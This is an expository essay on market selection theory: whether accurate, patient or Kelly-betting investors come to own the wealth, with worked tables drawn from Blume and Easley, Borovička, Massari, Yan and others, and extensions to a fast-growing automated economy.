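Real investors revise their beliefs. A Bayesian learner starts with a weight on each possible explanation. After each event, the learner multiplies every weight by the probability that the explanation gave to that event, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Wealth shares in the coin market change by the same rule. As Blume and Easley point out, the price of a heads claim always equals the forecast of a Bayesian whose starting weights were the investors' starting wealth shares.

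This also limits how accurate prices can become. If the only investors believe 55 and 60 percent, the one who believes 55 percent ends up with all the wealth and the price settles at 55 cents. A crowd can be more accurate than any of its members while their opposite errors balance, as when equally rich investors believe 40 and 60 percent. But *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market loses this advantage when it selects the most accurate person.

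A learner with a short list of explanations that includes the truth loses little. Suppose the learner gives equal weight to a 50 percent and a 60 percent chance of an event, and one of these is correct. In effect, half of the learner's money follows the correct belief from the beginning, so the learner's wealth never falls below half that of an investor who started with the same amount and knew the odds.

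A learner who considers every probability from 0 to 100 percent loses more. After T tosses, the learner's estimate of the probability is typically wrong by about 1/(2√T). The loss from an error is about twice the error's square, so the learner loses about 1/(2T) on the next toss. These shrinking losses add up to about half the logarithm of T. An investor who must estimate d numbers loses about d/2 times the logarithm of T in total.

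The table compares three investors with one who knew the odds from the start. The first always believes the chance of heads is 60 percent. The second learns a single number, the chance of heads. The third allows for odds that depend on the previous toss, so it learns two numbers, the chance of heads after heads and the chance of heads after tails. The figures assume that exactly half the tosses are heads and that heads follow heads as often as they follow tails.

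| Tosses | Always believes 60% | Learns one number | Learns two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 12% | 3% |
| 1,000 | about a billionth | 4% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | practically nothing | 1.3% | 0.03% |

Both learners eventually get the odds right, but the one with two numbers to estimate learns more slowly, and its wealth relative to the other's shrinks toward zero. Blume and Easley show that this result holds for Bayesian learners in general, provided they start with smooth weights over a range of explanations that includes the truth. The slower learner's relative wealth shrinks only as a power of time, so this takes far longer than the ruin of a stubborn investor.

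Having fewer numbers to estimate helps only if the simpler set of explanations includes the truth. Easley and colleagues show that a Bayesian whose set omits the truth settles on the closest explanation and keeps losing wealth at a constant rate relative to someone with correct beliefs, so the ratio of their wealth falls toward zero. Still, someone with a slightly wrong fixed belief can lose less wealth than a learner for a long time. For about 590 tosses, someone certain that heads has a 55 percent chance would typically stay ahead of the learner with one number to estimate. Competing learning algorithms face the same tension between speed and robustness.

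### When several investors survive

If two investors are equally patient and equally wrong, neither is driven out of the market. Suppose D believes a fair coin has a 40 percent chance of landing heads and E believes 60 percent. Each heads raises E's wealth relative to D's by half, and each tails lowers it by a third. One heads and one tails cancel out, so neither investor has a lasting advantage, but the ratio still moves a long way. If they start with equal wealth, E has 58 times as much as D after 55 heads and 45 tails. The lead keeps changing hands forever, and the price of heads wanders between 40 and 60 cents.

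A third investor, C, has correct beliefs but is just impatient enough to match D and E overall. When D and E have equal wealth, C can hold a third of the total. When E has 58 times as much as D, C's share is about 11 percent, and it shrinks further as the gap widens. With two or three possible events, D and E keep returning to equal wealth, so C survives but is rich for a negligible fraction of the time. Blume and Easley show that with four or more possible events, an investor whose beliefs lie between those of the other survivors vanishes. The imbalances in how often the events occur then follow a random walk in three or more dimensions, which may never return to where it started. The most accurate investor can therefore vanish while more patient investors with more extreme beliefs survive.

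Such cases show why comparing investors two at a time is not enough. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, gives the example of an investor who copies the richer of two others and bets evenly when they are level. One of the two believes a coin has a one-third chance of landing heads, the other believes two-thirds, and the true chance is one half. Whenever one of them takes the lead, the new leader had bet two-thirds of their wealth on the outcome that occurred, while the copier had bet half. When the two are next level, the copier has lost a quarter of their wealth relative to both. This happens infinitely often, so the copier's share of wealth shrinks toward zero. Yet the copier keeps overtaking whichever of the two is behind, and neither of them beats the copier in a direct comparison.

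Massari's condition covers this case. Among equally patient investors, an investor vanishes if and only if their beliefs give the actual history a vanishingly small probability compared with a Bayesian forecast that puts some weight on every investor's beliefs. Blume and Easley had instead added up each investor's expected error round by round. That measure wrongly implies that the copier ends up with everything, because the copier's forecast for the next toss is never worse than the others' and is sometimes better. Massari had already found cases where this measure fails in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013).

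Among investors whose consumption is shrinking toward zero, the less accurate one may even last longer. Suppose one investor has logarithmic utility and believes a fair coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads, while another has a utility curvature of 5 and believes the chance is 70 percent. If an investor with correct beliefs takes over the market, the first investor's consumption falls by 2.0 percent per toss and the second's by only 1.7 percent. The second investor's consumption falls more slowly because high curvature makes people spread their consumption more evenly over time.

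Adopting market prices as beliefs is safer than copying rich investors. In Massari's model, an investor with logarithmic utility who does this buys the same fraction of every asset, and so keeps a constant share of the wealth whatever happens. If this investor starts with a third of the wealth and invests alongside A and B, B eventually loses everything and A ends up with two-thirds. Poor forecasters can therefore avoid losing wealth to good ones by not betting against them. If everyone has a curvature above 1 and the lead among the other investors keeps changing, the passive investor ends up with all the wealth, because the others think assets are mispriced and save less in response.

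### When beliefs change the economy

All these results assume a true probability that does not depend on what investors believe. Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Doyne Farmer removed this assumption in a model where the chance of the next event equals the population's average belief. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), a comment on their work, explains that prices differ from the true odds because everyone's belief counts equally towards the odds, while the beliefs of the rich count for more in prices. People in the model also keep revising their beliefs, and those who die are replaced by newcomers with random beliefs. According to *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), disagreement therefore never ends, and bold bets make some people extremely rich for a time. Wealth becomes highly concentrated, but it does not steadily move to the best forecaster.

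Beliefs can also change how much capital there is. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy where AI equipment does tasks that workers used to do. Over a wide range of capital stocks, adding capital does not reduce its return. Capital owners also want to save more as they grow richer, so they are willing to hold a large capital stock at a lower interest rate. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high capital stock. If it starts at the low one and everybody prices assets correctly, it stays there.

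A period of excessive optimism can move the economy to the high level of capital. Investors overestimate what AI capital will earn, so its price rises and firms build more of it. The optimism fades as evidence comes in. For example, if investors initially expect an extra 4 percent a year and the initial speed of learning is 0.1, they still expect an extra 2 percent after ten years and 1 percent after thirty. If the capital stock passes a threshold before the optimism becomes too weak to support the boom, the economy continues to the high level even after prices correct. If investors learn too quickly, prices collapse and the capital stock shrinks back to where it started.

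In the successful case, wages end up higher, although workers receive a smaller share of income. Capital owners finance the transition by consuming less during the boom and accepting low returns. The model is illustrative and does not estimate how likely such a transition is. All its capital owners share a mistaken belief, so no wealth moves between them. If only some were optimistic and others could bet against them in complete markets, the theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley suggest that the optimists would lose wealth to the sceptics. The equipment the optimists had financed could remain, with the sceptics owning a growing share of it.

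## Risk-taking: when the Kelly rule wins and when it does not

Two owners can be equally patient and hold the same correct beliefs, yet grow rich at different rates because one of them takes more risk. Risk raises the average return on a portfolio, but it also slows compounding. The Kelly rule sets the level of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

### How much growth a risky asset adds

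Suppose an asset gains 20 percent in one year and loses 20 percent in the next. Its average return is zero, but a dollar invested in it becomes 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 dollars after two years, a loss of about 2 percent a year. Now suppose the owner doubles the investment at the start of each year by borrowing, interest-free, as much as they own. They gain 40 percent, then lose 40 percent, and have 84 cents left, a loss of about 8 percent a year. Doubling the swings roughly quadruples the annual loss.

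The general formula comes from the logarithm. If wealth earns a return x in one year, its logarithm rises by log(1 + x), which is about x − x²/2 when x is small. Averaged over many years, x² is roughly the square of the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. Take an owner who keeps a share π of wealth in a risky asset and the rest in a safe asset that pays r. If the risky asset pays e more than the safe one on average and has volatility σ, then

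growth rate of wealth = r + π × e − ½ × π² × σ².

If the risky asset has an excess return of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, growth above the safe rate is 5π − 2π² percentage points a year, where π is the share of wealth held in the risky asset. A share above 100 percent means the owner borrows at the safe rate to buy more of it.

| Share in the risky asset | Average return above the safe rate | Loss from volatility | Growth above the safe rate |
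|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 125% | 6.25 | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| 200% | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 250% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| 300% | 15.0 | 18.0 | −3.0 |

Growth is highest when the share equals e/σ², here 0.05/0.04 or 125 percent. This is the Kelly share, named after John Kelly, who worked out the rule for repeated bets in 1956. Equal misses above or below it reduce growth by the same amount, so an owner with 50 percent in the risky asset has the same long-run growth as one with 200 percent. In the standard model, an owner with curvature γ chooses the Kelly share divided by γ. A curvature of 2 gives a share of 62.5 percent and 2.3 points of extra growth, while a curvature of one half gives a share of 250 percent and no extra growth.

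The advantage of the Kelly rule over ordinary investing can be small. In the example, the wealth of an owner who holds the average portfolio grows only 0.125 points a year more slowly than a Kelly investor's, and an even split of wealth between them takes about 3,700 years to reach 99 to 1. Against an owner with half their wealth in the safe asset, the same shift takes about 400 years, and the cautious owner is still ahead after a century in 23 percent of cases. Kelly investors can borrow only what others lend, and all owners together hold exactly 100 percent of the risky assets. As Kelly investors come to own more of the total wealth, they therefore run out of people to borrow from. Once they own nearly everything, the excess return has to fall to 4 percent, the level at which Kelly investors hold 100 percent of their wealth in risky assets.

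### Why the highest average leads to ruin

On average, each extra dollar that an investor borrows and invests earns 5 cents a year more than the interest on it. An investor who maximises expected wealth therefore borrows as much as lenders allow. If lenders let this investor hold 300 percent of their wealth in the risky asset, then after 100 years the average fortune is about 3.3 million times what the safe asset would have produced, but the median fortune is only 5 percent of what the safe asset would have produced. About one outcome in 740 reaches the average, and these outcomes account for nearly all of the expected wealth. If lenders refuse to lend anything, the same investor holds 100 percent in the risky asset, and the median fortune grows 3 points a year faster than the safe asset. A borrowing limit can therefore leave this investor richer in the typical case.

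For an even-money bet that wins 60 percent of the time, the Kelly rule maximises long-run growth by staking 20 percent of one's money each round. An essay called *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* compares this with staking 8 percent over 100 rounds. With 60 wins and 40 losses, the Kelly bettor multiplies their money by 7.5 and the 8 percent bettor by 3.6. But the Kelly bettor loses more than half of their money in about 9 percent of runs, and the 8 percent bettor in fewer than 1 percent. In the essay's view, neither distribution of outcomes is better. This is right if the question is what a person should want, because an owner may reasonably care about things other than long-run growth.

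A bettor who maximises expected money stakes everything every round. After 100 rounds, the average result is 83 million times the original stake, but the chance of having any money left is less than 1 in 10²².

Some economists have argued that investors who take too much risk could survive as a group, since a few of them will be lucky. Blume and Easley discuss a version of this argument that Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann published in 1991. Their model has infinitely many traders, including some who take too much risk because they underestimate it. At every date, some of these traders have been lucky enough to keep the group rich. Blume and Easley object that real markets contain a finite number of people. With any finite number, however large, every such trader's share of wealth eventually goes to zero, and so does the group's.

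Suppose a million people each start with one dollar and, in every round, stake all their money on separate even-money bets with a 60 percent chance of winning. After 27 rounds, about one of them has any money left, and that person has $134 million. A million Kelly bettors who also started with one dollar each would have about $2.9 million between them, so the survivor holds 98 percent of the money. The survivor then has a 40 percent chance of losing everything in each further round. By round 40, the chance that any of the million still has money is about one in 750.

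An owner who starts far behind faces the same odds. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a larger share of future wealth to take unusual risks, and warn that they will probably go bust. If everybody spends at the same rate and can buy the same assets, an owner's wealth divided by a Kelly investor's neither rises nor falls on average, whatever portfolio the owner chooses. Someone with a hundredth of a Kelly investor's fortune who gambles until they either draw level or lose nearly everything therefore has about a one in a hundred chance of drawing level, since any other chance would change the average.

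### Why two theorems seem to disagree

Kelly investors win in two sets of results. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, each trader follows fixed rules for how much to save and how to divide the savings among assets. If one trader's rules give the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader ends up with all the wealth. Saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and betting the true probabilities achieves this. Rational people who invest in other ways can lose to people whose rules would not be rational for anyone. Trammell and Patel's version assumes equal saving rates and equal access to investments. If some owners invest roughly as Kelly investors do, the probability that they hold at least any given fraction of the world's wealth, such as 99 percent, tends to one.

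Yet the 2006 theorem holds that attitudes to risk have no effect on who survives. In that theorem people choose how much to save, and in the standard model the same curvature that determines their portfolio also determines their saving. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture from a free online course in economics, gives formulas for both choices. Under standard preferences they combine into a simple result:

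growth rate of wealth = (growth rate at the Kelly share − discount rate)/γ.

If total resources have a ceiling, owners cannot all keep growing richer. When the Kelly growth rate exceeds everyone's discount rate, they all try to grow richer and bid up asset prices until the two rates are equal. The right-hand side is then zero for every owner, whatever their curvature. The table shows how this happens if the safe asset pays nothing, the risky asset is the same as before, and everyone's discount rate is 3.125 percent.

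| Curvature | Share in the risky asset | Growth before spending | Fraction of wealth consumed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 156% | 2.93% | 2.93% |
| 1 | 125% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 2.34% | 2.34% |
| 5 | 25% | 1.13% | 1.13% |

The owner with a curvature of 5 earns 2 points less than the Kelly investor and also spends 2 points less. High curvature makes people fear a poor future, so those who expect low returns spend less to protect themselves. The lower spending exactly offsets the lower return only in an economy without growth.

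Which result applies therefore depends on who decides how much to spend. If every trust deed requires the trustees to pay out 3 percent of assets a year, cautious trusts cannot make up for lower returns by spending less, and the Kelly-like trusts outgrow them. Owners who adjust their spending to their prospects behave more like the people in the 2006 theorem. Evidence on large fortunes suggests that the rich leave most of their capital gains unspent, however large the gains, so the fraction they consume probably depends little on how risky their portfolios are. The equal-saving assumption looks like the better approximation for them.

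Accurate investors can also fall behind because they save less. Blume and Easley give an example with two traders, both with a curvature of one half, who can buy only a single asset, which doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, and the other believes it will triple their money. The optimist saves 37.5 percent of wealth each period and the accurate trader 25 percent, so the optimist's relative wealth rises by half every period. After about a dozen periods, the optimist has roughly 99 percent of their combined wealth. The accurate trader cannot bet against the optimist's mistake. If the market offered a separate claim on each outcome, the accurate trader could make that bet and the optimist would lose.

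The standard model does not cover cautious investors who dislike unknown odds. Blume and Easley report that Scott Condie (2008) studied such traders, who consider many possible probabilities and judge each portfolio by the ones that make it look worst. If the economy as a whole carries no risk, these traders survive by holding safe portfolios and have no effect on prices. If it does carry risk, traders with accurate beliefs earn the reward for bearing it and drive them out.

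### When dislike of risk and willingness to wait are separate

In the standard model, curvature measures both dislike of gambles and dislike of uneven consumption from year to year, but a person can have one without the other. Someone might refuse to stake a month's pay on a coin toss, yet happily live frugally for twenty years to earn slightly more interest. Recursive preferences, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989, use separate numbers for risk aversion, γ, and willingness to postpone consumption, ψ. When the return rises by one percentage point, planned consumption growth rises by ψ percentage points. The standard model is the special case in which ψ equals 1/γ.

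The economist Jaroslav Borovička used these preferences to test whether accurate investors still win. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, gives two groups the same preferences but different beliefs about how fast the economy grows. Neither group ever changes its mind. Suppose accurate investors own almost everything and a few optimists own the rest. Write ω for the optimists' overestimate of yearly growth divided by the volatility σ of the economy. Three effects then decide whether the optimists gain or lose ground each year:

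- Risk premium: the optimists hold more of the risky asset and earn the reward for doing so, which adds ω × σ to their growth.
- Volatility: their larger swings slow compounding, which subtracts (ω/γ) × (σ + ω/(2γ)).
- Saving: they expect high returns and adjust their spending, which adds (ψ − 1) × (ω × σ + ω²/(2γ)).

People respond to better prospects by saving more if ψ is above 1 and by spending more now if it is below 1, in which case the third effect turns negative. In the standard model, where ψ is 1/γ, the three effects add up to −ω²/(2γ), so the optimists always lose. Here ω²/2 is the optimists' relative entropy per year.

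*Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička 2011), an earlier version, explains why the standard model gives this result. Higher risk aversion raises the reward for holding risky assets, which helps optimists. But in the standard model it also makes people less willing to postpone consumption, so the optimists spend more of their wealth and lose what they gained. When risk aversion and willingness to postpone consumption can vary separately, these effects need not cancel.

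QuantEcon works through a case in which the economy's yearly volatility is 2 percent, the optimists overestimate its growth by half a percentage point, and ψ is about 1.5. The table applies the three formulas to four levels of risk aversion. The figures are percentage points of wealth growth per year, and small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

| Risk aversion | Risk premium | Volatility | Saving | Optimists' gain when they own little | Accurate investors' gain when they own little | Long-run result |
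|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.50 | −36.39 | +5.38 | −30.51 | −7.84 | Whoever gets ahead early dominates |
| 1 | +0.50 | −3.63 | +1.79 | −1.34 | +4.42 | Accurate investors dominate |
| 5 | +0.50 | −0.23 | +0.55 | +0.83 | +0.79 | Both survive |
| 12 | +0.50 | −0.06 | +0.37 | +0.81 | −0.08 | Optimists dominate |

The results change at risk aversions of about 0.39, 1.47 and 10.7. At a risk aversion of 5, each group's share of wealth grows whenever it becomes small. When accurate investors own nearly everything, the optimists' wealth grows faster because they take more risk and save more. When optimists own nearly everything, risky assets become so expensive that accurate investors profit by betting against them. Wealth keeps moving between the groups, and neither disappears.

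The Kelly rule helps to explain why a mistaken belief can make an investor's wealth grow faster. At a risk aversion of 5, the reward for risk in an economy of accurate investors is high enough that the Kelly share is 500 percent. Accurate investors hold only 100 percent because they dislike risk. The optimists' mistake leads them to hold 350 percent, which is closer to the portfolio that grows fastest. At a risk aversion of 1, accurate investors already hold the Kelly share, and the optimists overshoot it with a share of 1,350 percent. These positions are so extreme because the economy in the example fluctuates very little.

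QuantEcon derives the general condition that both groups can survive only if γ is greater than 1/ψ, which describes people who would rather learn early how an uncertain future turns out. Early luck can decide which group dominates only if γ is less than 1/ψ. When γ equals 1/ψ, the more accurate group always wins. Pessimists can also survive, but for a much narrower range of preferences, because they must bet heavily against the economy and expect to profit from it.

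A willingness to postpone (ψ) above 1 helps optimists, but they can recover without it. In QuantEcon's example, they can recover from near-extinction at any risk aversion above 1.45 if ψ is 1.5, above 3.05 if ψ is 1, and above 9.56 if ψ is one half. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in speculative markets*, reached a similar conclusion in a different model. He found that the trader with correct beliefs vanishes in some cases and that disagreement lasts forever in others, and that both outcomes persist under small changes in beliefs, attitudes to risk or the economy.

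Borovička considers many of the preferences that produce these results plausible, because economists use similar ones to explain share and bond prices. The results therefore weaken the claim that accurate forecasters must end up with the wealth. They do not show that optimists usually win, and they depend on optimists who keep making the same mistake for centuries. If the optimists corrected it, the two groups' beliefs would converge and neither would have an advantage.

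### Markets with very many small traders

Attitudes to risk can also matter under standard preferences if a market contains a huge variety of beliefs. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari 2019) gives the example of an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period somebody draws a ball, then returns it with another of the same colour. The fraction of red balls eventually settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Skilled traders see the urn's contents before each draw, so they know the exact odds. Each unskilled trader assumes a fixed chance of red and never revises it, and together their assumptions cover every number from 0 to 1.

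Whatever fraction emerges, a few unskilled traders believed in it from the start. These lucky traders do better than the skilled ones, who had to learn the fraction by watching the urn. The luckiest traders' advantage grows over time, but fewer and fewer traders remain close enough to the right fraction to share it. The two effects cancel, so the unskilled group as a whole forecasts exactly as well as the skilled group.

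Saving then decides which group wins. Each unskilled trader thinks market prices are wrong and expects to profit from them. If curvature is below 1, this expectation leads unskilled traders to save more than skilled traders, who eventually lose all their wealth. With a curvature of one half, each hundredfold increase in the number of draws cuts the skilled group's consumption relative to the unskilled group's by a factor of ten. If curvature is exactly 1, both groups survive. If it is higher, the unskilled save less and are the ones who lose their wealth. Prices become accurate in every case, because the lucky survivors are those whose beliefs match what happened. Estimates of people's curvature are usually above 1, so skilled traders would normally win.

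Massari's result assumes infinitely many traders, an assumption Blume and Easley criticised in the argument about lucky risk-takers. Their objection is weaker here. If a million people repeatedly stake everything on a bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, probably none will be left after a few dozen rounds. But if a million traders hold evenly spaced beliefs about the composition of an urn, one of them will be so close to the truth that the error matters little over hundreds of billions of draws. Luck can therefore sustain a group for a very long time if its members differ only in their beliefs about a single number.

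### Whether altruists should take more risk

Altruists have a particular reason to tolerate risk. A person's second million adds less to their own happiness than the first, but if they donate it, it may buy as many malaria nets as the first. On this view, a donor should care about the average outcome and ignore the risk. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, held such a view. Constantin writes in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that they believed altruists should bet more than the Kelly rule recommends.

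The argument is weaker than it looks even as a guide to doing good. A small donor's extra million buys as much as the last one only if other donors do not become rich at the same time. If they all own the same shares, the donor gains when the cause already has plenty of funds and loses when it most needs money. The argument works better for bets that other donors do not share, such as a new company, although new companies tend to rise and fall with the rest of the market.

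If spending stays the same, more tolerance of risk helps an altruist's share of the world's wealth up to the Kelly portfolio and harms it beyond that. In the first example, moving from 50 to 125 percent in the risky asset adds 1.1 points of growth a year, and going to 250 percent removes all of the extra growth. If other owners hold 100 percent, the altruist gains on them only by holding between 100 and 150 percent. Complete indifference to risk almost surely makes the altruist's share of wealth shrink toward zero. If everybody else follows the Kelly rule, it does not raise the average share either, because every portfolio then leaves the average unchanged.

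Altruists with the same aims can do better by sharing their risks. Suppose 100 of them each put everything into a venture with an excess return of 20 percent and a volatility of 80 percent. Alone, each has a growth rate of 20 − 32 = −12 points a year. If the ventures are independent, and the altruists pool their wealth and redivide it equally every year, their combined volatility is 8 percent and their wealth grows at 19.7 points a year. This requires the successful to keep funding the unsuccessful, and the gain shrinks if the ventures tend to fail together.

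How much altruists spend usually matters more than how they invest. A foundation that spends 5 percent of its assets a year loses 4 percentage points a year to a patient owner. Even if that owner kept only half their wealth in the risky asset, a perfect Kelly portfolio would let the foundation recover just over 1 of those points.

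## One index for all three traits, and how fast it works

Real owners differ in several traits at once. One may be patient but overconfident, another well informed but quickly satisfied, so comparing them requires weighing the traits against each other. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) does this for the standard model with a survival index, a single number that combines discount rate, curvature and belief error. In that model, an owner survives if and only if they have the lowest index. Because the traits can offset one another, a slight difference in preferences can let an investor who is persistently and badly wrong dominate the market.

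### Where the index comes from

Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, study the same model and write the index as

survival index = ρ + γ × g + ½ × δ².

Here ρ is the discount rate, γ is curvature and g is the compound growth rate of total output. The last trait, δ, is the error in the owner's forecast of growth, divided by the volatility of output. Suppose output grows 2 percent a year with a volatility of 3 percent, and an owner expects growth of 2.5 percent. Then δ is one sixth, and the error adds about 1.4 percentage points to the index. If this owner has a discount rate of 1 percent and a curvature of 2, the index is 1 + 4 + 1.4 = 6.4 percent.

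The formula follows from the condition for a plan that the owner cannot improve. For every possible history of events up to year t, the owner buys consumption until

(discount factor)^t × believed probability × value of an extra dollar = constant × price of a dollar in that history.

Divide both sides by the true probability of the history, and follow the logarithm of each part from year to year. The discount factor lowers the left side by ρ a year. The ratio of believed to true probability lowers it by ½δ² a year on average, which is the relative entropy of the owner's beliefs. The value of an extra dollar falls by γ times the growth of the owner's consumption. On the right side, the price divided by the true probability falls at some rate k, which is the same for everybody because everybody faces the same prices. Setting the two sides equal gives

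growth of consumption = (k − ρ − ½δ²)/γ.

Subtracting g, the growth of the whole economy, gives the growth of the owner's share:

growth of share = (k − survival index)/γ.

k can't stay above the lowest index, because the consumption share of the owner with that index would then grow forever. It can't stay below the lowest index either, because every share would shrink, and the shares add up to one. So k settles at the lowest index, and every other owner's consumption share shrinks at a rate equal to the gap between their index and the lowest one, divided by their own curvature. Wealth shares shrink at the same rate in the long run, once prices have settled and each owner consumes a steady fraction of wealth.

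A Kelly portfolio also grows at rate k, so for an owner with correct beliefs the formula reduces to the one that combines saving and risk-taking. When owners have recursive preferences, no fixed index ranks them, because who gains can depend on who is already rich.

The model also assumes that investors never correct their mistakes. Cvitanić and colleagues defend this by treating optimism as a lasting trait, like attitude to risk. They add that new shocks to the growth rate may keep undoing what investors have learned.

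### How much patience one unit of curvature costs

In the index, growth multiplies curvature but not the other two traits. One extra unit of curvature is therefore the same disadvantage as 2 extra points on the discount rate when the economy grows 2 percent a year, and the same as 30 extra points when it grows 30 percent a year. The 30 percent rate is an assumption about an automated economy, chosen to show what very fast growth would do.

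The table compares three owners with a rival who has a discount rate of 1 percent, a curvature of 1 and correct beliefs. Each owner differs from the rival in one trait.

| Difference from the rival | Index gap at 2% growth | Years until share falls to a hundredth | Index gap at 30% growth | Years until share falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 3% | 2 points | 230 | 2 points | 230 |
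| Forecast error of 0.2 volatilities | 2 points | 230 | 2 points | 230 |
| Curvature of 2 | 2 points | 460 | 30 points | 31 |

Faster growth makes selection by curvature fifteen times faster but leaves selection by patience as slow as before. At 30 percent growth, an owner with a curvature of 1 and a discount rate of 29 percent would outgrow a perfectly patient owner with a curvature of 2.

Growth can also reverse the ranking of an accurate owner and a mistaken one. Suppose both have the same discount rate, but the accurate owner has a curvature of 2, while the mistaken owner has a curvature of 1.9 and the forecast error that adds 1.4 points to the index. At 2 percent growth, the accurate owner's index is lower by 1.2 points. At 30 percent growth, the mistaken owner's index is lower by 1.6 points.

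### An example without risk

Without uncertainty, consumption grows at (r − ρ)/γ. An owner without wages reinvests enough of the return for wealth to grow at the same rate and spends the rest. Suppose owner A has a discount rate ρ of 0 and a curvature γ of 2, while owner B has a discount rate of 2 percent and a curvature of 1.

| Return | A spends, as % of wealth | A's growth | B spends, as % of wealth | B's growth |
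|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 8% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| 32% | 16% | 16% | 2% | 30% |

A's wealth grows faster than B's when the return is below 4 percent, and more slowly when it is above. At a return of 32 percent, A spends eight times as large a fraction of wealth as B, although A cares about the future as much as the present. A expects to be so much richer in ten years that another dollar then will hardly matter. B still benefits a lot from an extra dollar when rich, so B leaves more invested.

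The example works whether the growth rate or the return is given. In Yan's model, output grows at a given rate and the interest rate adjusts. In an automated economy, where machines build more machines, technology may fix the return, and growth then depends on how much owners save. Either way, the owner whose consumption grows fastest has the lowest index at the resulting growth rate.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption about A's spending. Few people have faced a return of 32 percent for long, and the rich today leave most of their capital gains unspent. If A's heirs kept spending 2 percent of their wealth out of habit, they would keep pace with B and their curvature would make no difference. Selection therefore works against quickly satisfied owners only if their satisfaction leads them to spend more. Some probably would, since a family whose wealth grows by a third every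 year has little reason to hold back.

### How slow selection on beliefs is

When owners have the same preferences, only beliefs separate them. Yan's calibrations showed that selection is then "excessively slow". Under the formula with a curvature of 2, the owner who expects growth of 2.5 percent when the true rate is 2 loses 0.7 percent of their share a year, so the share takes about 660 years to fall to a hundredth of its original size. The mistake is also hard to notice, because with a volatility of 3 percent, the average growth rate over 36 years still has a standard error of half a point, as large as the mistake.

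Faster growth alone would not change this, because owners with the same curvature have the same growth term. It depends on the size of the errors relative to volatility. The table shows three ways an automated economy might differ from today's.

| Economy | Growth | Volatility | Forecast error | Cost in the index | Years until share falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2% | 3% | 0.5 points | 1.4 points | 660 |
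| Only growth rises | 30% | 3% | 0.5 points | 1.4 points | 660 |
| Errors and volatility rise as much as growth | 30% | 45% | 7.5 points | 1.4 points | 660 |
| Fifteen years of events in each year | 30% | 11.6% | 7.5 points | 20.8 points | 44 |

The last case is the most natural reading of an economy that runs faster. Volatility then rises only with the square root of speed, because good and bad surprises partly cancel. Measured per calendar year, the disadvantages of curvature and mistaken beliefs both become fifteen times as large, while discount rates stay the same. Patience would then matter one-fifteenth as much, relative to the other two traits, as it does now.

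The number of independent bets also matters. An investor who is wrong about many unrelated stocks loses a little on each, and the losses add up. According to Fedyk and Walden (2007), in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces*, the time needed to wipe out irrational investors is in many cases inversely proportional to the number of stocks, so if it takes 500 years with one stock, it takes about one year with 500. With figures fitted to the American stock market, they estimate about fifty years. Real stocks tend to rise and fall together, so there are fewer independent bets than stocks.

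A later calibration in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) gives a similar speed. An investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of their wealth in about 25 years. That is about 11 percent a year, far faster than plausible differences in patience would produce. The estimate applies to people who pick stocks based on their mistaken beliefs. Someone who holds the whole market but is wrong about economic growth is closer to Yan's case.

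Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, proves that when beliefs change over time, an investor vanishes if and only if the sum of their squared errors grows without limit. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel, so someone who swings between optimism and pessimism loses as much as a permanent optimist whose errors are the same size. Someone whose errors fade quickly enough survives. Suppose an investor with a curvature of 2 starts with an error of 0.2 volatilities, which halves every ten years. Over all future time, these errors cost the investor about 7 percent of their wealth relative to an accurate rival's. If the error never faded, they would lose 1 percent every year.

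Among investors who learn, the one with the less accurate belief can also last longer. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) extends the index to investors who estimate growth partly from a public signal. In one of its examples, the true correlation between the signal and the shocks to growth is 0.5. An investor who thinks the signal is worthless outlasts one who believes the correlation is above 0.89, although the second investor's belief can be closer to the truth. Trusting a noisy signal too much makes forecasts jump around, which hurts the investor.

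Owners who have lost nearly all their wealth can still influence some prices. In an example by Cvitanić and colleagues, a pessimist whose share of wealth is bound to shrink towards zero values payments in the distant future more than the surviving owner does. Even when the survivor consumes a hundred times as much as the pessimist, interest rates on very long loans move back towards the level the pessimist would have set. Long-term interest rates are therefore a poor guide to who owns the capital.

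### When people become harder to satisfy, or easier

The index assumes that an owner's curvature is the same at every level of consumption. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, dropped this assumption for two investors with the same preferences but different beliefs. They found that the worse forecaster vanishes if total resources stay within fixed bounds or if curvature stays below some limit. If consumption and curvature can both rise without limit, the worse forecaster may survive.

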